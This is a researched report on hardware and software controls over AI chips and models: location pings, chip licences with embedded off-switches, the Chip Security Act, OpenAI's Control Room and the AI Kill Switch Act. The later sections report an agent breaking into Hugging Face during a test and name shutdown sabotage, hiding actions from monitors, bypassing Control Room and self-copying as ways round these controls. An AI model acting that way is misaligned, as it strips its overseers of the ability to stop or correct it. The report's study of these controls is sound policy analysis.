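If the landmark accepts only replies within 5 ms, no chip in China can pass. The last column accounts for radio waves, which travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. A determined smuggler could in principle build a chain of relay towers that carries replies faster than fibre. A cautious verifier would therefore use the higher speed, which extends the 5 ms limit from 500 km to 750 km, but Shenzhen is still far outside that range.

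Precision is a bigger problem than speed. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would easily pass the Singapore test. A landmark in Singapore is also of little use for checking a chip that belongs in Hanoi, because the fastest possible replies from Hanoi and Shenzhen differ by only 4 ms, and detours in real cables can easily add that much. The verifier needs a landmark in or near Hanoi, and likewise near legitimate customers elsewhere in the world. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. It is also harder to fake than GPS. A GPS receiver works out its position from faint radio signals that someone nearby can imitate, and it reports the result through a machine that the operator controls.

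The ping is hard to fake because an operator can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look nearer. That would take a signal faster than light, or a signature on the nonce before the nonce arrives, which is impossible as long as nobody can predict it. Unintended delays also make the chip look farther away. If it takes 3 ms to produce its signature, it looks 300 km more distant than it is, so the signing has to be quick. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close by, but a slow reply might mean a congested line, a roundabout route or a chip in China. The test can't distinguish between these, so somebody has to investigate.

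### What happens if the key leaves the chip

The landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the signing key. If a smuggler extracts the key from a GPU, a cheap computer in Singapore can sign every nonce on time while the GPU works in Shenzhen. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from Intel servers, though not from Nvidia's GPUs.

Location checks have one advantage over attestation, which a single stolen key can defeat. Each chip has to reply to a landmark using its own key, so a smuggler with 2,400 H100s has to extract 2,400 keys. At that scale, physical attacks that take hours per chip would be expensive, but exploiting a flaw that lets software read the keys would not.

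*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper by Tee and Happel at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes identifying a GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of a key. Such fingerprints generally come from small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. The paper's proof of concept recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

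A chip's physical quirks are harder for a smuggler to copy into a laptop than a key is. But the tests were small, and accuracy was perfect only in the best case. A working system would have to recognise individual chips among hundreds of thousands, over years of heat and wear, and take each fingerprint through software on the operator's machine. It would also have to tie the fingerprint to a reply that arrives within a few milliseconds. Otherwise, a genuine GPU in Shenzhen could supply the fingerprint while another device in Singapore supplies the timing. The idea seems promising as an extra check on the key, but it is a long way from replacing it.

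### Chips that do not answer, and chips that anyone can rent

Leaving pings unanswered is easier for smugglers than stealing keys. A cluster in China can train models without any outside connection, and a ping does nothing to stop a chip that doesn't respond. The system would therefore mostly produce a list of chips that have stopped responding.

Many of the silent chips would have an innocent explanation. Chips in shipping crates or warehouses have no power, others break, and some customers keep their clusters offline for security. If exporters had sold a million chips abroad and 2% were silent on a given day for such reasons, BIS would have 20,000 false leads on top of the real ones. Repeating the checks over months would shrink the list, since stored chips eventually go into service, but somebody would still have to visit the rest. That worries people who know the agency. Transformer's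 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that a crackdown on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Better leads would help BIS choose where to send its few inspectors, but would not increase their number.

Location checks also reveal little about how a chip is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. An American firm might be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, along with many others, to train models. The ping comes back in time in either case. Location checks also can't detect a Chinese developer who rents computing power abroad instead of smuggling chips, so a government that cares about who trains on the chips needs separate rules for remote access.

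### What CSET found when it compared the methods

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. It compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, the ping method and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

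They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the ping method met all four criteria. The rest failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. This is unsurprising when the party under suspicion operates the camera or keeps the inventory.

To choose between the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The ranking therefore does not depend on the particular figures the team varied. It also makes sense, because an inspector has to travel to each site repeatedly, while a landmark can time thousands of chips a day once it is running. Semiconductor Engineering's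 *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how chip companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate, which is unworkable for millions of chips. A ping can only flag a possible diversion, so CSET wants inspectors to follow up the leads.

The total cost is less certain. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost under $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years, the price of 20 smuggled GPUs at the rate in the H100 order above. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems to imply a higher figure. The two groups are probably counting different things. A global network of landmarks, a register of every exported chip and staff to follow up on chips that don't respond would cost more than software that signs a nonce.

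The register matters because chips change hands. A reseller in Malaysia knows its own customer but not the customer's customer, so if each seller is responsible only for its own sale, a chip can be lost track of by the second or third sale. CSET therefore recommends that a single entity know where each chip should be, however often it is resold, and report any chip that turns up elsewhere. BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could take this role. For running the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid the conflict of interest a chip maker would have in looking for evidence against its own customers. As with attestation, the third party would still depend on the maker for the chips' keys.

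The authors are supportive but not enthusiastic. They expect location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but say its "significant shortcomings" limit its net value and have had too little attention. Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling the extra cost would deter, and describes the aim as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings, because stopping every chip is impossible. That standard is fair, and much lower than the one implied by some of the rhetoric in Congress.

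### From a House bill to the defence bill

The Act began as a stricter proposal. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill that would have had regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence. The bill that eight lawmakers from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, now H.R. 3447, dealt with tracking. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would have required makers of AI chips, before exporting them, to include technology that verifies their location.

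Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version the same month. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it covered chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, which would need "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could be export certificates, regular check-ins with a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. By 15 July 2025, a draft of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) had made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for setting standards for these mechanisms.

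The Act does not include Foster's start-up lock. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause, from a version that predates March 2026, saying the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This stops Commerce from using the Act to demand a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one, though Nvidia publicly refuses to, and Congress could require one in another law. The Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it concludes that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches.

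The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security mechanisms. The first example listed is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Ping-based verification is another option, and Commerce decides which mechanisms are sufficient. The Act could therefore take full effect without any change to the chips if Commerce accepted periodic audits.

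The other passage gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from the Act becoming law to require that every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country have a mechanism that can reliably show whether it has gone somewhere illegal. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only to techniques that are feasible and appropriate at the time. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement would be due by December 2027, which is tight but plausible. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to methods that policymakers could put in place soon, also uses a horizon of about one year.

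Few bills of this kind pass alone, so supporters of the Chip Security Act looked for a larger bill to attach it to. In July 2026, they moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person who had to agree, and he did so on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

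The text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that day that the bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within the week. These requirements are evidently the Chip Security Act's part of the package. At that date they were close to becoming law but had not passed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licence requirement addresses the rented GPU in Singapore, which tracking alone would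 miss.

The chip measures gained momentum partly because Congress had turned its attention to Nvidia after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling GPUs to China. Megaspeed says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business.

### Is it feasible, and is it enough?

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology is unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more relaxed in private, and that its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)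 summarises the interview. This is one lawmaker's recollection. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

Other evidence suggests that the basic function is achievable. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and the independent experts Reuters consulted agreed. Two sources also told Reuters that Alphabet does something similar with its own AI chips to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

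In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor how their GPUs perform across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether it could help against smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has at home. If the estimate of 450,000 chips is even roughly right, the smuggling is substantial.

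None of these examples quite refutes the industry association. Alphabet tracks chips in its own buildings and wants to find them. Nvidia's customers use Fleet Intelligence for their own purposes, and a smuggler would not use it. Locating a chip is easy when its owner cooperates, and Nvidia's people may have had that in mind when they said "of course". It is harder when the owner has physical access and a reason to lie, and nobody has shown a system that can do it at scale under those conditions. To that extent "untested" seems fair, but "infeasible" is harder to defend because CSET reached the opposite conclusion and the committee text requires only techniques that are feasible.

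Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two objections that don't depend on legal expertise. The committee text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random or short-notice ones, so an operator can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors have long made unannounced visits for this reason. The deadlines are also longer than in the May 2025 version, which Rehman attributes to industry pressure. A year is a long time to wait when the United States may be losing hundreds of thousands of chips every two years, although Commerce can act sooner.

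The objection that tracking is unworkable is weaker when applied to the ping method. Tech Policy Press considers real-time tracking infeasible at scale because chips sit in servers inside opaque, many-layered infrastructure. But a ping requires an occasional signed reply, not visibility into the building. It gives a distance in hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to rule out China.

If a chip fails the test, the Act as the committee passed it gives BIS a reason to investigate, but by then the chip may have been in use in China for months. Congressman Foster wants to go further, and next year he intends to introduce a bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. A chip would have to show a valid licence before it could connect.

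## Licences and off-switches inside the chip

Congressman Foster's planned licence to operate would fix a weakness of location checks. A smuggler can ignore a ping, and nobody can send a shutdown order to a chip that is offline in an unknown building. A licensed chip instead stops on its own unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep pressed. For AI chips, researchers call it offline licensing, because the chip can check its permission without a live connection. The adversary is again the operator, and the licence should make a stolen or smuggled chip useless.

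### A permission that runs out

O'Gara and colleagues describe a three-part scheme that draws on earlier proposals by two of their co-authors, Gabriel Kulp and James Petrie. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out.

1. At the factory, the maker stores a device number D and the licence provider's public key pk in memory that nobody can rewrite.
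2. The operator asks the provider for a licence. The provider could be the chip maker, a regulator or an international body.
3. If the provider agrees, it writes a short message L containing D, a serial number n that is higher than the last one, and a budget B. It signs the message with its private key, s = Sign(sk, H(L)).
4. The operator passes L and s to the chip, over a network or on a memory stick.
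5. The chip runs Verify(pk, H(L), s). It also checks that D is its own number and that n is higher than the last serial number it accepted.
6. If everything matches, the chip records n permanently and sets its meter to B.
7. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or drops to a much lower speed until it receives another licence.

The signature prevents the operator from forging a licence. The device number prevents one licence from unlocking many chips, and the serial number prevents a chip from using the same licence twice.

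All of this depends on a counter that only goes up. If the chip kept n in ordinary rewritable memory, the operator could copy that memory, load a licence, use up its budget, then restore the copy and load the same licence again. Antifuses prevent this. They are microscopic links that a burst of voltage closes permanently, so a chip that closes one for each licence cannot return to an earlier count. A licence a day for five years uses 1,825 of them. The chip also has to save or discard any unused budget when the power goes off, so that the operator cannot refill it by restarting the chip.

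People often imagine such a licence with an expiry date, but a chip can't easily tell the date, because the operator controls the machine's clock and its power supply. A budget avoids the problem. The meter could count operations, energy or data moved to memory, and Petrie's earlier proposal favours clock cycles, which are easy to count and roughly track the amount of computation. For a chip running at 1.7 GHz, 30 days of continuous work comes to

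1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

The drawback is that an idle chip keeps its budget, so a 30-day licence could last a year. A provider that wants to withdraw permission also has to wait until the chip has used up its remaining budget. Smaller budgets shorten the wait, but the operator has to renew more often.

A budget for one chip doesn't cap a training run either. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes offline licensing part of a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, and mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. At its peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 would need more than 300 years to reach that ceiling, but 100,000 of them would reach it in about 28 hours. To enforce the ceiling through licences, the provider would have to know which chips are working together.

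Much of the technology already exists. The signature check is the same one that secure boot uses, and Intel sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions in some of its processors. Signed firmware, which Petrie proposed in 2024, would be the quickest way to license AI chips. But an attacker would have only one check to defeat, and might make the chip skip it by disturbing the voltage at the right moment. Nvidia would also have to remove the option of running its GPUs without the GSP firmware.

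### Thousands of locks on one chip

A year later, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed replacing the single check with thousands of small ones in the chip's circuits. Each check sits in a security block, which contains a random number generator, a signature checker, a meter and a small piece of the chip's ordinary circuitry, without which the chip's results are wrong. That piece might add numbers, or send data left or right depending on the first bit of its address.

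When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and its piece of machinery does not work. Each block generates a nonce, and the chip sends these nonces to the licensing authority, most likely through the owner. The authority signs each nonce it approves. A block that receives a valid signature on its own nonce adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs until the allowance reaches zero and it stops again.

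The nonce takes the place of the serial number. An old licence carries an old nonce, so it works again only if a block happens to generate the same number twice. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.6 × 10¹³ licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of them is

3.6 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

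An operator can restart the chip to get a fresh nonce, but even a billion restarts only raise the chance to about 10⁻¹⁶.

The blocks hold only a public key, so the operator has no secret to steal from the chip. This is an advantage over attestation, which TEE.fail broke by stealing keys from servers. An attacker has to change the circuits or make them malfunction instead, which is harder when there are many blocks. Suppose an attacker can bypass one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of bypassing all n blocks is then 0.999ⁿ. With 1,000 blocks, more than a third of the attacked chips would survive in working order, but with 10,000 blocks only about one in 22,000 would. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At those odds, it would run out of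 chips before reaching that goal.

The attempts may not be independent, though. Ten thousand copies of the same circuit share the same design errors, so an attacker who finds a logical flaw in one has found it in all of them. Petrie's remedy is to mix several kinds of block on one chip. An attacker might also settle for the part of a chip where the bypasses worked, since makers routinely sell large chips with a few faulty cores turned off.

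| Kind of block | What a valid licence contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | A signature on a random nonce | A faulty random number generator, or a quantum computer that can forge signatures |
| Counter | A signature on the block's number and an antifuse count | Interference with the voltage that writes the antifuses |
| Shared key | A response made with a secret key that the block also holds | An attacker may extract the key |
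| No cryptography | 50 bits that the nonce selects from a stored secret of 10,000 | Each licence reveals part of the secret |

Petrie estimates how long the last kind would resist attack. A hundred licences over five years reveal at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. A new nonce then requires about 25 bits the attacker does not know, which takes up to 2²⁵ guesses, or a year at one guess per second. That estimate looks too high, because if the attacker can restart the block after each wrong guess, some nonces will require mostly bits the attacker already knows. The expected number of attempts then falls to (4/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million, which would take about six weeks even with a one-second delay for each nonce and another for each guess. Each success would allow only about a month of use, so the block might still be a useful extra.

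The transistor estimate is based on published circuits. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie reports no prototype and gives no dollar estimate. The added area is probably the smallest part of the expense, since designers would also have to fit the blocks among the chip's busiest circuits, make sure no useful path bypasses them, and test that they never stop a legitimate customer.

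The scheme would also need about 230,000 signatures per second for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, unless the designers found a way to approve many blocks at once. Petrie expects each chip to send out about 10 kB of nonces per round, but that is only enough for a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 would send 160 kB. Either amount might worry an operator who keeps a data centre offline to protect its models.

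### The limiter Nvidia sold

Nvidia has already sold millions of chips with a built-in limit that some of their owners badly wanted to remove. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. Nvidia responded with a limiter, later named Lite Hash Rate, that roughly halved a card's speed at mining Ethereum without slowing games.

The limit was mostly software. Nvidia's driver detected the characteristic pattern of Ethereum's calculation, and the driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another so that a miner could not just edit the driver. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that left out the limit on its first limited card. Mining programs had restored limited cards to about 70% of full speed by late summer and to full speed by the spring of 2022, so the limit delayed miners for a little over a year. Ethereum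 abandoned mining a few months later.

The people who defeated Lite Hash Rate wrote software at home and never had to open a chip. This suggests that any limit in drivers and firmware would be vulnerable to a hostile operator with more money and a stronger motive. Licensing would be harder to evade in one respect, because a licence meter counts all work alike, whereas Lite Hash Rate had to recognise a forbidden calculation that miners could disguise. But licensing in signed firmware would share the weakness exposed by the leaked driver, since it depends on the maker never signing a version without the check.

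### The H20 dispute

Lite Hash Rate annoyed miners, but the H20 caused diplomatic trouble, even though nobody had shown that it contained an off-switch. The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with export rules. In the summer of 2025, after the US government lifted restrictions on the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about "tracking and positioning", at a time when US lawmakers were considering tracking requirements.

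Nvidia answered the next week in English and Chinese. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs have any of these features and argued that they never should. He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. He cited the Clipper chip, where researchers found fundamental flaws and built-in government access undermined users' confidence. He also rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can locate or wipe remotely, because the owner chooses to use that feature. He compared a hardware kill switch instead to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

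Much of this is aimed at secret switches, but a licence need not be secret. The maker could publish the circuit design, the public key and the rules for granting licences, so buyers would know about all of them before paying. The owner can record every message between the chip and the provider. A licence key decrypts nothing, unlike Clipper's keys, which officials could use to read private data. Petrie also recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that the factory added nothing to the design.

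Such an audit is difficult because a random nonce looks exactly like encrypted data, so a suspicious owner cannot rule out that the chip is leaking secrets in its licence requests. Blocks that use a counter instead of a random nonce avoid this, because the owner can predict every request. The Chinese government also probably wouldn't trust an audit of an American chip unless its own engineers took part, which would require Nvidia to show them its designs.

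Disclosing a control mechanism does not answer the objection to someone else having control. The parking brake in Reber's comparison would be just as unwelcome if the dealer had mentioned it in the contract. Nvidia announced the Lite Hash Rate limit and gave owners no official way to turn it off, but nobody could use it to disable a card remotely, as somebody could with an expiring licence.

### Who could misuse the switch

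A thief who stole the provider's private key could license any chip, which would make the scheme useless but would not interrupt anyone's work. Destroying every copy of the key would be much worse, because all the chips would stop as their budgets ran out. As precautions, Petrie proposes backups in several countries, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days. Licences of that length would give operators time to restore a broken connection or carry the nonces out on a storage device.

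The licence provider is harder to guard against. A government that controlled it could stop renewing a foreign customer's licences during a trade dispute, or use the threat to win concessions. A chip maker in the same position could raise its prices after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much power to restrict chips could hinder legitimate business and infringe on personal freedoms. Nvidia mentions that GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, where a lapsed licence could endanger people. A rule that covered only high-end data-centre chips would exempt most of that equipment, though hospitals also rent computing power from data centres.

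One protection is to require several parties to approve each licence. In the simplest version, the chip stores n public keys, one for each party, and accepts a licence only if it carries valid signatures from at least k parties. Alternatively, the parties can each hold a share of one private key and jointly produce one signature, so the chip needs only one public key. Either way, any k parties can grant a licence, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing to sign.

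| Signatures required | Parties needed to grant a licence | Parties able to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The table shows why the choice of k would be contentious in a treaty. A country that fears its rivals' AI projects wants a high k, so that it can veto their licences. But a high k also lets those rivals veto licences for its own chips, and with a deadman's switch a veto would shut the chips down. A low k protects each country from being cut off, but lets a few friendly signatories approve almost anything. A middle value may be tolerable if the parties trust at least some of the others. Otherwise they would probably prefer a mechanism that only reports what chips are doing.

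With several independent signatories, a thief also has to break into several organisations. Automation could weaken this protection. At hundreds of thousands of signatures per second, people could not review each request, so every party would run software that approves requests by rule. If all the parties ran the same software, a single flaw could give an attacker every signature.

### Switching off a misbehaving model

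Stopping a model is easier for the AI developer that runs it than for a regulator facing a smuggler, because the developer owns the chips, knows where they are and wants the switch to work. Richard Ho had this case in mind when he proposed kill switches in the systems that coordinate clusters, alongside on-chip telemetry and secure enclaves. The developer would keep the keys, so the political objection mostly disappears.

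OpenAI had a chance to build in these features when it designed Jalapeño, its first chip, with the semiconductor company Broadcom. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes how the chip reduces data movement and balances computing, memory and networking, and reports that early samples were already running a model in the laboratory. The announcement mentions no off-switch, enclave or safety telemetry, and its quotation from Ho is about performance. Jalapeño may still contain security features, since companies do not always advertise them, but OpenAI has not presented it as the safer hardware Ho called for.

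According to the announcement, OpenAI's models helped design the chip, which went from first design to the start of manufacturing in nine months. If other companies can work that fast, adding security blocks to a new chip might take less than the several years usually estimated, though replacing the chips already in use would still be slow.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, outside the chip, that tracks the jobs on its research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps.

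1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or stops the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission.
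4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses the request.

The 35 seconds come from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so the engine doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate. If Control Room crashes, or if somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests until the service returns. In November 2026 the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company says it already has separate means of withdrawing models from its public services, which run on a more centralised system.

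Neither account mentions any hardware component. OpenAI's broader summary of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists alignment, sandboxing (keeping a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, but no chip features. Control Room still works much like an offline licence, because a job needs a current permission and loses it by default if the issuer does not renew it. But the check runs in software on the same infrastructure as the model, so a model that took over the inference engine could skip it. Ho raises this concern about software safeguards in general.

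A licence check in the chip would survive that attack, but it would stop the chip far more slowly. Petrie assumes two licences a day, so a chip could keep working for up to 12 hours after the provider stopped renewing them. Matching Control Room's 35 seconds on 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would require almost 29 million signatures per second. The blocks also cannot distinguish between models, so withholding licences would stop every job on the chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could tie a licence to particular model weights, but has not designed them. For a developer that controls its own building, a switch on the power supply is simpler than either and needs no cryptography.

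US lawmakers have focused on requiring companies to keep some kind of off-switch. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The bill would apply to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

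Such a company would have to maintain "a technical capability" to stop the model's output, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down. It would also have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime, and the department would verify that it did. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

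The bill does not require anything to be built into a chip. Software like Control Room could probably meet its requirement if it covered the company's public services. The company would hold the keys, and the government could order it to use them. The government would then have no remote control of its own, but it would rely on the company to obey.

The bill's main gap is its definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the definition excludes structured testing and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that brought it attention. Lieu wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met in January, but it was still in committee at the end of November. The Senate had blocked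 a similar bill from Senator John Kennedy in September.

Some critics think the discussion is premature. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring and thinks AI systems are not yet taking over computers by themselves and resisting being turned off. The first part of that view is less reassuring after the July breach, in which the agent got into another company's system, though an agent that can break in is still far from being impossible to stop. If a model copied itself to outside machines, neither Control Room nor an order under the bill would stop the copy, because both act on the developer's own service. The machines' owners would have to find the copy and turn it off, unless the chips needed a licence that somebody could refuse to renew.

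## Limits on the connections between chips

A licence for one chip doesn't limit the size of a whole training run, so some proposals would limit the connections between chips. These limits would prevent an operator from combining chips into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, but leave them useful for smaller jobs. A related proposal would cap the amount of data that can leave a data centre, to protect the operator from theft.

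### Why large training runs need fast links

Developers usually speed up training through data parallelism. They give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each step, every group has its own list of proposed changes to the model's parameters, called gradients. The groups have to average these lists before continuing.

Suppose the gradients come to 200 GB, which is about right for 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. NVLink on an H100 has a nominal speed of 900 GB/s, so the exchange takes

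200 GB / 900 GB/s ≈ 0.2 seconds.

At 1 GB/s it takes 200 seconds. If the computing part of each step takes 6 seconds, the chips are busy 97% of the time with the fast link and 3% of the time with the slow one. (Real clusters split the transfer among many links and overlap it with computing, so this is a simplification.)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Meta trained it mostly on groups of 128 H100s, with a step every 6.2 seconds. Each group had to send about 812 GB of gradients per step and receive as much, or 131 GB/s in each direction. A group of the same size that only answers prompts needs at most about 85 KB/s to receive text. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as answering prompts, so in principle a slow link could stop the training without affecting a chatbot.

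### A fixed set of chips

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, turned this into a proposal in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in January 2024. They wanted a way to export chips that US rules would otherwise block. The maker would assemble the chips into a fixed set, or pod. Chips in the pod would communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside it.

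O'Gara and colleagues describe how chips could enforce limits on their own connections. The maker authorises each chip to connect only to the others in its pod, and a hardware root of trust protects that list. The chips test for altered firmware or additional chips, and shut down if they find any. In an alternative design, the adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it exchanges data with and accepts only a limited number of partners, which a regulator can raise or lower. Encrypting the links, as Blackwell already does, would support either design, because a chip without the key can't use the traffic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds a version in which a guarantee processor requests outside approval for each list of destinations, optionally with a bandwidth limit.

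The adjustable cap is more flexible, but attackers could try to forge the command that changes it. It also lets whoever holds the signing key break up a customer's cluster, which is the same political problem that licences raise.

Both designs are easier to evade than licences, because an operator doesn't have to defeat the lock on every chip. Each pod can average its own gradients first, so only one copy of that average has to cross to the next pod. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry that average between pods. An operator could also route data through the CPU instead of the direct links, though this would be somewhat slower.

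Broken chips are a more ordinary problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes in its simulations that each chip is interrupted once a year. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have an interruption about every three days. Most would presumably be brief, but a chip that fails for good leaves a permanent gap unless the maker has a secure way to admit a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question.

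*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that building the limit into chips would take three to five years and require replacing the chips in use, while a version that uses ordinary network equipment would take one to two years. Links inside a pod of 128 chips would run at 400 gigabits per second or more. Between pods, a physical switch would allow only 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. Inspectors would visit at random and watch the switch through cameras, without seeing any code or weights. Each pod might also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case somebody hides a transmitter inside.

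This version needs no secret keys and no trust in Nvidia, but a government that wanted to leave the agreement could flip the switches back. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate fixed sets as medium for both tamper resistance and ease of implementation, which seems fair.

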